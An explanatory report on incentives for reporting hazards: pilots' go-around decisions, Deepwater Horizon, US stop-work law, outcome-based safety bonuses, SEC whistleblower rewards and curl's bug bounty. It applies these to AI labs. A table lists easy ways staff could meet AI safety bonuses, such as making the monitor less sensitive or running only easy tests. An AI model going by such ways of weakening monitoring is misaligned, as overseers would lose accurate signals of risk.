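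The project's researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why they continue unstable approaches. About half had experienced both a go-around and a landing from an unstable approach within the past five years. The researchers randomly chose which of the two events each of these pilots described, to avoid comparing cautious pilots with bold ones. Scores in the table run from 1 to 6, and higher scores mean stronger agreement.

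| | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the approach risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Say their company reprimands go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| Say their company reprimands unstable landings | 50% | 45% |
| Felt afterwards that they should have decided differently | 1.43 | 4.15 |

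Fear of the company explains very little here, since almost no one expected a reprimand for going around and both groups were confident of support. The groups differed greatly in how dangerous they thought the approach was. In terms of the halting formula, airlines have already cut the personal cost of a needless halt to almost nothing, but pilots still continue because they think a real hazard is very unlikely.

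The survey has two weaknesses on this point. The researchers randomised which event each pilot recalled, but not the weather during it. Pilots who described a go-around more often reported wind shear and poor visibility, so some of those approaches probably were more dangerous. Pilots who landed also know that they landed safely, which may make the approach seem less risky in memory. The regret in the last row suggests that many of them nevertheless thought they had taken a chance they shouldn't have.

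Colleagues also had some effect. Of the pilots who described a go-around, 56% remembered somebody prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who described landing. Peer pressure to land was slightly stronger among those who described landing. Many pilots thought the rules were unrealistic and believed they could correct an excessive speed or rate of descent until they had descended to about 500 feet.

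Only about a quarter of 128 airline managers were willing to estimate how often the industry's crews obey the go-around rule, and their average guess of 20% was nearly seven times the true figure. Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft breaks even one limit, but many set their flight-data systems to flag an approach only when it breaks more than one. A pilot could reasonably conclude that managers don't mind approaches that break only one limit.

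Landing was probably the sensible decision in some of the 97% of unstable approaches that crews continued, because the rule requires too many go-arounds. Going around has risks of its own, and crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis argue that crews should go around only when landing is the riskier choice, and they recommend loosening criteria that catch very low-risk approaches. But this cannot excuse all the landings. Pilots evidently do distinguish bad cases from mild ones, yet in American data they went around from only 16% of egregiously unstable approaches.

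In *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), Britain's Civil Aviation Authority reports that such landings have increased. Its data for 2024 and 2025 indicate that continuing an unstable approach makes a mishap 80 to 100 times more likely, most often a hard or late landing or a tail strike on the runway. Even so, almost every such landing could go well. If a normal approach led to a mishap once in 100,000 times, a continued unstable one would do so about once in 1,000, and a pilot could take the risk for years without seeing any harm. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that crews and airlines misread these uneventful landings as proof that the safety margin was acceptable.

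The authority wants airlines to assure crews that they will never suffer for going around. On the evidence above, that assurance alone will not change much. A more promising measure is to reverse the burden of proof. A captain who continues an unstable approach should be able to name a specific hazard that made going around riskier on that occasion. The authority also wants pilots to practise going around more, because it suspects that some lack confidence in the manoeuvre. In the earlier survey, though, pilots rated their ability to go around equally highly whichever event they described.

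A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis, off the record, that their crews obey the rule nearly 100% of the time. Nobody has verified those figures, but if they are roughly right, the industry's 3% compliance rate has more to do with habit than with the difficulty of the decision. The project's preferred remedy is an automatic alert that the approach is unstable, so that nobody has to argue with a captain about it.

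### The Deepwater Horizon

Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had the authority to stop the job. On 20 April 2010, gas surged up from the well and exploded. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

A few hours earlier the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping the oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure inside the well, which would stay down if the cement was holding. It kept climbing back, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, somebody suggested that a "bladder effect" in the heavy drilling fluid was responsible, an explanation for which the commission found no sound basis. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow there, and decided that the well had passed. They then began replacing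 the heavy fluid, which had been holding the gas back, with lighter seawater.

Nobody used the authority to stop work, because the people reading the gauges accepted a harmless explanation for the readings. They were more like the pilots than like workers who had been silenced. Fear may still have played some part. In a survey of the crew a few weeks before the explosion, 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and Transocean, which owned the rig, paid bonuses that depended partly on its safety record. Investigators could not determine how much this influenced the test, partly because some of the men who interpreted it died that night.

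American regulators later required stop-work authority offshore. The rule may well help in other cases, but the rig's crew already had that authority. They needed somebody to insist on treating an unexplained 1,400 pounds of pressure as a failed test of the well until they could prove otherwise.

### How sure does a worker have to be?

US law gives most private-sector workers only the narrower right to refuse a dangerous task themselves. Two Supreme Court decisions set different standards for how much evidence of danger workers need to do so.

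In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen that hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch falling parts. Less than two weeks earlier, a colleague had fallen through it and died. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company put written reprimands on their files. An OSHA rule prohibited retaliation in such cases, and the court upheld it unanimously in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). The rule protects a worker who meets these conditions:

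- She refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
- A reasonable person in her position would conclude that there was a real danger of death or serious injury.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through the usual official channels.
- Where possible, she has asked her employer to correct the problem and got nowhere.

The worker does not have to prove that the screen would have given way, but her fear must be reasonable as well as sincere. The court noted that her employer need not pay her for work she refuses to do, and that she risks dismissal or a reprimand if a judge later decides her fear was unreasonable.

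In *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974), foremen at a Pennsylvania coal mine had logged false airflow readings while the ventilation, which keeps explosive gas from building up, was at less than half its normal level. The miners walked out when the company let foremen involved return to work. A federal appeals court held that an honest belief in the danger was enough to justify the walkout, but the Supreme Court required the union to present "ascertainable, objective evidence" of an abnormally dangerous condition.

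The two rulings interpret different laws and do not contradict each other. The Whirlpool workers refused one task for a few hours. The miners shut down a mine even though their union's contract required disputes to go to an arbitrator. A union could also easily present a strike about something else as a strike about safety. It makes sense to ask for stronger evidence when a halt costs more and a neutral person is available to examine that evidence.

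Workplace procedures often mix these standards. SLAC lets employees decline tasks they "feel" pose undue risk and requires people to stop work when they perceive a hazard, but it also cites the federal rule that protects refusals based on reasonable belief.

This invented example compares the costs of each standard. Suppose workers at AI companies sincerely believe on 1,000 occasions that a run is dangerous. In 500 cases they have only a hunch, and one of the hazards is real. In 400 they have evidence that would worry a reasonable colleague, and 20 are real. In the other 100 they have logs or measurements that would satisfy an outsider, and 40 are real. As before, each needless halt costs $5 million. The last three columns give the combined cost of needless and missed halts under three assumptions about the cost of a missed halt.

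| What the worker needs | Needless halts | Missed halts | Total cost at $50 million per missed halt | At $500 million | At $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | 939 | 0 | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Reasonable belief | 440 | 1 | $2.3 billion | $2.7 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Objective evidence | 60 | 21 | $1.4 billion | $10.8 billion | $105.3 billion |

Each standard is the cheapest in one of the three columns. Demanding objective evidence is sensible if the hazards are modest. A company that faces a possible catastrophe should protect every sincere halt, even though about 94% of them will be needless. That advice depends on how many hunches people have. If there were 5,000 hunches and still only one real hazard among them, protecting every halt based on them would cost about $27 billion and would no longer be worthwhile, even if each missed halt cost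 $5 billion.

The table also assumes that every protected worker will halt work and that no unprotected worker will. The pilots show that the first assumption is unrealistic. A reasonable-belief standard may deter workers further, because they cannot know beforehand what a judge will consider reasonable, and a cautious worker will wait for better evidence than the law requires.

The employer usually holds the objective evidence, a problem the table leaves out. The miners would have needed airflow records to prove their case, but foremen had falsified them. In AI development, the company owns the logs. The engineer on Friday night has a reasonable belief almost at once, but she may need hours to collect evidence that would satisfy an outsider, and the data will keep leaving while she does.

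## Do safety bonuses make workplaces safer or reports rarer?

The foremen at the Pennsylvania coal mine falsified their airflow readings. A company's safety records can become just as misleading, without anyone intending it, if the company pays people for low injury counts. These payments, called outcome-based safety bonuses, might be $100 for each worker who finishes the year without a reported injury, or part of an executive's pay that depends on the company's accident rate. Activity-based bonuses instead pay workers for actions such as pointing out a hazard or suggesting a repair.

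Both kinds are common in American factories. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a survey-based report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates that 22% of manufacturers had outcome-based schemes in 2010 and 14% had activity-based ones. Clients may be part of the reason, since a factory that needs a low injury rate to win contracts has an obvious incentive to pay bonuses for one. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose clients had asked for their injury rates paid outcome-based bonuses, compared with 13% of the rest.

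### Two ways to lower a count

The number of recorded injuries depends on how many people get hurt and on how many of them report it. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and workers report 80 of them. The company introduces a bonus, and the next year's count is 48. Any of these could have happened:

| What changed | Actual injuries | Share reported | Recorded injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers took more care | 60 | 80% | 48 |
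| Workers hid more injuries | 100 | 48% | 48 |
| Some of both | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| The factory became more dangerous and workers hid far more | 120 | 40% | 48 |

The count has fallen by 40% in every row, including the one in which more people got hurt.

A bonus also rewards hiding an injury much more than avoiding one. Suppose a worker will receive $1,500 if she reports no injury this year, and she can cut her chance of injury from 3% to 2% by taking more care. The extra care raises her expected bonus by only $15, but if she hurts her wrist, hiding the injury earns her the full $1,500. She already had good reasons to avoid getting hurt, so the bonus adds little to them, but without it she may have had no reason to hide an injury.

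A company rebuilding part of the San Francisco Bay Bridge offered workers up to $1,500 each, but only if nobody reported a recordable injury, meaning one serious enough for the official log. According to OSHA (2016), California's State Auditor found that the scheme had probably caused significant under-reporting. Group bonuses are especially risky because an injured worker who speaks up also costs her colleagues their bonuses. In a crew of 20, a single report could cost the crew $30,000 in total. Once somebody has reported an injury, an all-or-nothing bonus also gives the others no further reason to be careful until the next period begins.

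Managers have more power than workers to prevent injuries, since they can buy machine guards or slow the line. A bonus might therefore do more good if it went to them. But managers also decide what goes in the log, so they have more ways to hide injuries.

### What the studies found

Few researchers have tested how safety incentives affect injuries or reporting. Of the 26 American studies published between 2001 and 2011 that met GAO's standards, six evaluated incentive schemes. Only two of those examined whether the schemes changed reporting, and neither found an effect. These findings offer limited reassurance, because one study covered only activity-based schemes and the other relied on nurses' accounts. It asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, but they could not know about injuries that their colleagues had concealed.

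Three of the six studies did find lower injury rates. Two of these combined both kinds of bonus, so it is unclear which kind worked. The third, published by Hinze in 2002, is the most useful of the six. It separated the two kinds and found lower injury rates with activity-based schemes and no effect from outcome-based ones. Paying for safety suggestions gives nobody a reason to hide an injury, so the lower rates are more likely to be real. However, companies that pay for suggestions may also be better run in other ways, which could explain the lower rates. GAO also cautions that the findings of the six studies can't be generalized to all workers.

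*Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (Pransky et al., 1999) surveyed workers doing similar jobs at three industrial facilities where managers wanted to reach zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but over 85% had symptoms they connected with their work. Symptoms alone do not always belong in the injury log, so a fairer comparison is with the 30% who had lost time or needed restricted duties. These figures imply that at least five in six workers with a problem that serious had not reported it.

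The workers said they feared reprisals, thought pain was a normal part of work or ageing, had seen managers ignore earlier reports, or did not want to lose their usual job. Pransky and colleagues concluded that the bonuses had an indirect but significant influence, but acknowledged that showing this more clearly would require data from similar facilities without bonuses or from before the schemes began. The survey is good evidence that the logs were badly wrong, but much weaker evidence that bonuses were to blame.

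By October 2011, OSHA inspectors had compared employers' injury logs with medical records and interviewed workers at 264 worksites. GAO found that almost half the sites had errors that would have changed their official injury rate, although the most common mistakes were minor, such as miscounting the days someone was off work. Because OSHA had not chosen the sites at random, and three-quarters of them had some kind of bonus, disciplinary policy or post-accident drug test, the audits cannot show how much any of these policies contributed to the errors. Nationally, employers' logs probably miss between a third and two-thirds of injuries, and they would miss many even without bonuses, since some workers never connect an illness with their job.

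The best clue to how workers hide injuries comes from Morantz and Mas (2008), which found that injury claims fell substantially after a large retail chain began drug-testing employees who had accidents. GAO reports evidence that employees may have stopped reporting minor injuries, which are easy to conceal. The same reasoning could apply to bonuses. If sprains disappear from the log while fractures, which are hard to hide, continue at the old rate, workers are probably hiding sprains. This test is imperfect because a company may really have prevented more sprains than fractures, and a small site has too few fractures to compare.

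GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, several of whom believed that outcome-based bonuses discourage reporting, particularly when the reward is large and the injury is easy to hide. GAO concluded that the way a company manages safety matters more than any single scheme, and that a bonus may do no harm where people trust their managers. That is plausible, but a company is unlikely to know when its workers are afraid. BP's refinery in Texas City paid bonuses for low injury rates before an explosion in 2005 killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that workers there had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions.

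### OSHA's rules on bonuses

OSHA uses injury logs to decide which workplaces to inspect, so bonuses that distort the logs can misdirect its inspections. In 2011 it barred outcome-based schemes at workplaces in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. Officials in one region estimated that almost a fifth of their participants were breaking the new policy.

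OSHA's 2016 rule against retaliation went further by making it a violation to withhold a bonus because an employee reported an injury. The rule also let the agency act without a worker's complaint, whereas the older law required one within 30 days. Companies could still pay people for following safety rules, finding hazards or helping to investigate near misses, which are events that could have hurt someone but did not.

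Two years later, OSHA (2018) reinterpreted the same rule, telling its regional offices that employers may withhold a bonus over a reported injury if they have taken adequate precautions to make sure employees feel free to report. OSHA acknowledged that a promise of no retaliation may not be enough when employees would lose a substantial reward by reporting. It suggested adding a reward for identifying unsafe conditions, training on the right to report, and a way to measure whether employees are willing to report. Employers may always reward employees for reporting hazards or near misses.

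The new interpretation replaced OSHA's guidance from late 2016, but the rule stayed in place. The memorandum was still on OSHA's website in August 2026. A later OSHA notice, *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements; Withdrawal*, dropped a proposed column for muscle and joint disorders in 2025 and left employers' recording duties unchanged.

The earlier interpretation was easier to enforce because an inspector could see whether a company had withheld a bonus. Under the later one, the inspector has to judge whether workers felt free to speak. Measuring workers' willingness to report is probably the most valuable of the suggested precautions, since it would help a company distinguish between the cases in the table. However, an employer with a flattering injury rate has less reason to adopt this precaution than any of the others.

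### Transocean's best year

Transocean awarded its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year eleven men died on its Deepwater Horizon rig. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) reported that the most senior managers received two-thirds of their possible safety bonus. Safety accounted for a quarter of their total cash bonuses, and the chief executive's total cash bonus was $374,062, according to Insurance Journal's *Oil Rig Firm Transocean Awards Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Tragedy* (2011).

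Transocean told shareholders that, despite the tragedy, it had recorded the "best year in safety performance" in its history, based on its total recordable incident rate and total potential severity rate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked how Transocean had calculated these rates. It also asked why the company had paid safety bonuses for 2010 after citing deaths in 2008 and 2009 as its reason for paying none for those years. Transocean (2011) replied by offering to revise its disclosure.

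Transocean may not have hidden any injuries. An incident rate counts events per 200,000 hours worked, and a death normally adds as much to it as a cut that needs stitches. Transocean's rate for 2009 was 0.77, its best up to then, although four of its employees died in accidents at work that year. If a company's staff work 40 million hours a year, a rate of 0.77 means 154 incidents. Nine more deaths, the number of Transocean employees killed on the rig, would raise the rate only to about 0.82, and preventing ten cuts that need stitches would more than offset the increase.

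An outcome-based bonus can fail even when everyone reports honestly, because the common injuries it counts may have little to do with the rare disaster. Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries, but they don't prevent blowouts. Transocean's second measure was meant to reflect how severe an incident could have been, and Transocean says it also improved across the fleet in 2010. Transocean's compensation committee could have avoided the embarrassment by cancelling the safety bonus after any death, as it had in the two previous years. That would have been fairer to the victims' families, but it still wouldn't have given anyone a reason to question a strange pressure reading before the explosion.

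After the story spread, the senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the families, Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

### Immunity for pilots who report

American aviation encourages safety reports with an incentive other than money. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

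The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, then set up a national reporting scheme. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over handling the reports in 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, anyone involved in a flight can report a hazard or a mistake. NASA's analysts remove the names and return a dated receipt to the sender, and they may warn airlines or the FAA about what they learn.

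The sender gets limited immunity. If the FAA later finds she broke a rule, it will not fine her or suspend her licence as long as she can show she filed a report within ten days. The breach must have been inadvertent, and she must not have committed another in the past five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. In terms of the engineer's private threshold, the scheme makes speaking up less risky but does not reward her for being right.

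Pilots have sent in well over a million reports, so the offer clearly attracts people, but it also attracts trivial reports. A pilot who strays briefly from her assigned altitude may file a report only to protect herself from a penalty, even if nobody could learn from it. An unnecessary report does less harm than an unnecessary halt, because it takes an analyst a few minutes and delays no flights. The scheme cannot provide a count of hazards, because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that it has become more dangerous or that its pilots have become more worried about penalties. It is also hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

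### Quotas and prizes for near misses

Some employers require a fixed number of near-miss reports, while others give prizes for them. There is little good evidence on whether either practice produces useful warnings. The study of activity-based schemes that GAO reviewed found no effect on the reporting of injuries and near misses, but it relied on workers' beliefs about reporting at their workplace. Other research in the review linked policies that require near-miss reports to better reporting of injuries. Neither result gives much information about the quality of the reports.

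A quota is likely to produce padding when it exceeds the number of near misses worth reporting. Suppose 50 workers must each file two near misses a month, or 1,200 a year in total, at a site with only 300 worth reporting. Even if the workers find all 300, the other 900 reports will be padding. If each takes half an hour to read, that is 450 hours a year spent on problems like loose mats and badly parked trolleys. The quota can also hold back good reports, because a worker who has already filed two in March may save the next one for April.

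A monthly prize for the best report avoids this problem because a trivial report is unlikely to win. One manufacturer in GAO's survey rewarded the best safety suggestion each month, and also gave everyone lunch if no injury had caused lost time. The prize encouraged workers to speak up, while the lunch gave them a reason to hide injuries, though it was probably too small to persuade many people to hide a broken finger. OSHA's examples of good incentives are also modest, including T-shirts for safety committee members and a party after company-wide training. Small rewards like these show workers that their reports are wanted, while giving them little reason to invent hazards.

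### What an AI lab would count

An AI company that wanted to pay for safety would have to choose something to count. Most of the likely candidates have an honest way to earn the money and an easier one:

| What the bonus counts | Honest way to earn it | Easier way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Few recorded security incidents (outcome) | Build a stronger sandbox | Log incidents as routine faults |
| Few serious alerts from the monitor (outcome) | Remove the tasks that provoke them | Make the monitor less sensitive |
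| Hazard reports filed (activity) | Look harder for problems | Write up harmless oddities, perhaps with a model's help |
| Safety tests completed (activity) | Run tests the model might fail | Run many easy tests |
| Hazards fixed (activity) | Repair the cause | Choose small problems and split them up |

Outcome-based bonuses look worse in an AI lab than in a factory. A factory worker who hurts her wrist knows about it, and a doctor may have a record. An AI team can keep its incident count low without hiding anything, simply by not investigating. Software logs could serve the same purpose as medical records if someone outside the team checks a sample of them for unreported events. But if the team can also adjust the monitoring, it controls both the count and much of the evidence that could contradict it.

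Even a small bonus might do a lot of damage. In the earlier example, an accident would cost the engineer on Friday night $10,000. Suppose her company also pays each member of her team $10,000 for a quarter without a confirmed security incident. If she halts the run and the hazard is real, she loses the bonus. If she lets the run continue, the leak may not come to light until after the company has paid. The bonus she would lose by halting a dangerous run cancels out the $10,000 she would save by avoiding an accident. If she cares only about her own money, she gains nothing by stopping the run, even when she is certain of the danger. Her colleagues would lose their bonuses too, so they have a reason to tell her it is probably the logging tool.

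## Do rewards for whistleblowers bring in true reports or false ones?

Unlike a bonus for a clean record, which pays people to keep quiet, a whistleblower reward pays them to report problems. A public authority gives money to someone whose information leads to a penalty or a recovery. On the evidence so far, these rewards bring in more true reports, and few people seem to lie outright to get them. But they can also bring in many useless reports, especially when filing one takes almost no effort.

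A report can fail because the whistleblower lied, made an honest mistake, or told the truth but gave the authority nothing it could use. Official figures rarely separate these cases, so it is hard to tell whether rewards bring in true reports or false ones.

### How the SEC pays

The best-known scheme belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the country's financial markets. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions for an award:

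- The whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC or another authority asks her about the matter.
- Her information must be original, which means that it comes from her own knowledge or analysis.
- It must lead to a successful case in which the penalties exceed $1 million.
- The SEC must actually collect the money. The whistleblowers in a case then share between 10% and 30% of what it collects.

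If the largest possible award is no more than $5 million, the SEC normally pays the full 30%. In bigger cases it considers how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. She does not have to report inside her company first, but doing so may increase her share. Taking part in the fraud or unreasonably delaying her report may reduce it. The SEC cut eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025.

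A whistleblower can report to the SEC anonymously if a lawyer files for her, though the SEC must learn who she is before it pays. Lawyers in this field usually work for a share of the award, so they have a reason to turn away hopeless cases. Anyone willing to give her name can file online without a lawyer.

Knowingly lying to the SEC is a crime, and a liar forfeits any award. The SEC can also permanently bar a person who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, as it did to five people in fiscal 2025. But people claim awards only after a case has ended, so someone who sends thousands of worthless tips and never claims an award does not trigger that rule.

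### Two people and 14,000 tips

Two people sent at least 56% of the SEC's whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, which ended that September. The SEC said at the time that the two had submitted more than 14,000 tips, and Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, gives the total as 24,980. The same pair sent about 7,000 tips the year before, according to Carlton Fields, another law firm, and about 12,000 the year after.

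| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two heavy filers | From everyone else | People who received awards | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 | 68 | nearly $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 | 48 | $60 million |

The two heavy filers account for essentially all of the apparent growth in tips in 2024. Tips from everyone else stayed flat that year, then rose by more than a third in 2025.

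In fiscal 2026 the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Smoak (2026), who writes for a firm that represents whistleblowers, still calls the agency stingy in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that other whistleblower lawyers say AI is causing a surge of tips. The SEC's total number of tips fell slightly, but if the two heavy filers sent far fewer than before, everyone else must have sent more.

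In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 560 tips for every person it rewarded, but this ratio does not show how many tips were false. Awards usually concern tips from years earlier, and a true tip may go unrewarded because it describes a violation too small to qualify, repeats what the SEC already knows, or arrives when nobody has time to pursue it. As with halts, a low share of rewarded tips does not prove that people report too readily. The SEC does not include a count of tips that proved to be lies in its annual report.

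Bad tips mostly do harm by using up the time of the people who read them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, cites an estimate that 30 to 50 employees handle the SEC's tips. By Beri and Baker's figures, if 40 people shared 27,000 tips a year equally, each would get nearly three new tips every working day, on top of the old ones. A whistleblower lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Payouts to Whistleblowers Plummet Amid Record Surge in Tips* thought that even 18,000 tips created a real risk that the agency would miss serious harm to investors.

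### How large should a reward be?

A larger reward persuades more people to report, but some of the additional reports may be false. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) presents an economic model of this problem and of the harm people may suffer for reporting. In such a model, if false reports succeed often enough, a company will expect to be fined whether or not it obeys the law, so it has less reason to obey.

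Suppose an AI company would save $20 million by skipping a legally required safety test, and the fine for skipping it is $100 million. These numbers are invented.

| | Chance of a fine if it skips the test | Chance of a fine if it runs the test | Extra expected fine for skipping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10% | 0% | $10 million | Skip the test |
| Reward, careful investigators | 50% | 5% | $45 million | Run the test |
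| Reward, careless investigators | 50% | 35% | $15 million | Skip the test |

In the last row, a company that breaks the law is five times as likely to be penalized as in the first, yet it still breaks the law. Deterrence depends on how much more likely a company is to be penalized if it breaks the law than if it obeys, and false reports reduce that difference.

Givati finds that the best reward rises over some ranges and falls over others as whistleblowers have more to lose by reporting, and also as the risk of a false report grows. A plausible reason is that greater personal losses call for a higher reward only until the sum needed to persuade honest employees would attract too many dishonest ones. He also finds that paying whistleblowers is better than employing more investigators when the risk of false reports is small.

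An authority can reduce the risk of false reports by punishing liars. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021) conclude in *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud* that the punishment has to grow with the reward. For example, if a fabricated report has a 1% chance of earning $10 million and a 20% chance of bringing a penalty, the expected reward is $100,000, so the penalty must exceed $500,000 to make lying unprofitable. Doubling the reward would double the penalty needed.

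The accuracy of courts matters just as much. If they accept 5% of lies instead of 1%, the penalty in this example must exceed $2.5 million, which few employees could pay. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore argue that rewards are not viable where courts are imprecise or the penalties for false reports are mild. Severe retaliation makes false reports harder to deter, because honest people then need larger rewards to come forward, and larger rewards require tougher penalties for lying.

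The penalty also has to apply only to people who lie, not to those who are merely wrong. Suppose the authority cannot tell the two apart, and one failed report in five leads to the $500,000 penalty. An honest engineer then faces an expected loss of $100,000 whenever her suspicion proves mistaken. That is twice the $50,000 that a needless halt cost the engineer on Friday night. It would keep her quiet about all but the clearest hazards, so the penalty would stop most early reports along with the false ones.

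### What researchers have tested

Some of the best evidence comes from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the US government. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, usually 15% to 30%.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Health-care companies send many of their bills to the government, so their employees could often sue under the False Claims Act, while employees in most other industries could not. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds and 14% of the rest. The researchers looked for signs that the rewards had encouraged frivolous suits and found none.

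This is rare direct evidence about weak claims in real cases. But health care differs from other industries in many ways besides the reward, and the sample contains only frauds that were discovered. A frivolous suit is also not quite the same as a false one, since a court may dismiss a true claim for lack of proof and a company may settle a false one to end the case.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) addresses the first of these weaknesses. It uses appeals court rulings that increased the financial incentive to sue under the act in some parts of the country. People filed more suits where the incentive grew. The Justice Department investigated those suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted meritless suits, those shares should have fallen. The study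 can't rule out that false suits also increased, though by less than true ones, but the average suit seems to have become stronger.

Neither study includes much about what happens when anyone can file a report for free. A person who sues under the False Claims Act normally needs a lawyer, and a lawyer who is paid only for winning will reject most weak cases before they reach court. Reports submitted through the SEC's online form don't go through this screening.

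Laboratory experiments can control the reward exactly. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo had volunteers play managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could break the law at the public's expense, and an employee could expose it. Financial rewards made employees considerably more likely to report, and did not substantially weaken the influence of wanting others' approval. Expecting to be judged by others encouraged reporting when the public could see the harm clearly and discouraged it when the public could not. Public judgment could therefore discourage AI workers from reporting, since their employers' hazards are mostly invisible to outsiders. But the employees in the experiment were deciding whether to expose real lawbreaking, so it cannot show whether rewards lead people to make false reports.

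*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants could lie to gain protection from dismissal. This protection is valuable to an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work. When employees could get it by claiming to believe that wrongdoing had occurred, both true and false reports increased. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. The problem was smaller when protection required factual support. So people do lie when lying benefits them and has few consequences, at least in a laboratory, where nobody faces prison or a ruined reputation.

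Economists who support rewards tend to say that lying has been rare. FREE Policy Briefs, a series of economic research summaries, reports knowing of only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reports, and VoxEU says that US evidence suggests they have not been a major problem. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for rewards, says there is no evidence that rewards cause false reports. These statements are probably right about deliberate fraud, but they would be more convincing if somebody had checked a random sample of failed tips to find out why they failed.

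### When money displaces conscience

A reward can also discourage some people who would have reported without one. They may not want to look as if they did it for the money, or they may take the offer as a sign that reporting is a business transaction and no longer a duty.

In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked more than 2,000 American employees how they would respond to wrongdoing at work under different laws. The size of a reward mattered most when people did not find the wrongdoing especially offensive. When they did, a reward could be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and small rewards looked particularly unwise.

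Suppose 100 employees know about a hazard and 30 would report it because they think they should. A $1,000 reward persuades five others to report but puts off ten of the 30, which leaves 25, fewer than with no reward. A $1 million reward puts off the same ten but persuades 40 others, which brings the total to 60. The small reward may also make the average report less reliable, because it replaces some people who cared about the hazard with people who wanted the money.

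Those figures are only an illustration, and survey respondents do not always do what they say they would. Butler and colleagues, who watched people make choices for real money, found little displacement. Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which Beri and Baker cite, concluded that rewards increase reporting overall but that the evidence on displacement is mixed. Displacement seems to be a good reason to avoid token payments for serious hazards, but a much weaker reason to avoid large payments.

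### curl ends its bounty

The National Whistleblower Center argues that false reports are rare because an authority pays only after checking the information and winning a case. A small software project's experience suggests that this safeguard stops working when reports take almost no effort to write.

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and billions of devices contain it. In 2019 the project began paying a bounty to anyone who found a security flaw in it. It paid only for flaws that its own team had confirmed. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) why the project closed the scheme at the end of that January. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, so it had been useful. But while over 15% of reports had once proved genuine, fewer than 5% did in 2025.

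Many of the bad reports came from people who had asked a chatbot to find a flaw and sent in whatever it wrote. This can be a sensible gamble. If a confirmed flaw earns $1,000 and a report takes an evening's work worth $100, the report is worth writing only if its chance of being right is above 10%. If a chatbot writes the report in a minute and the sender values that minute at $1, the chance only has to be above 0.1%. The same reward now gives people a reason to send reports that are a hundred times less likely to be true. The sender may have no idea whether the report is right, so a false report need not be a lie.

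Checking reports did not become easier at the same rate. Several of curl's volunteers might each spend half an hour or more on a report before they could dismiss it. The project warned that it would ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. Buccirossi and colleagues recommend this kind of penalty, but it was weak against strangers who could return under another name.

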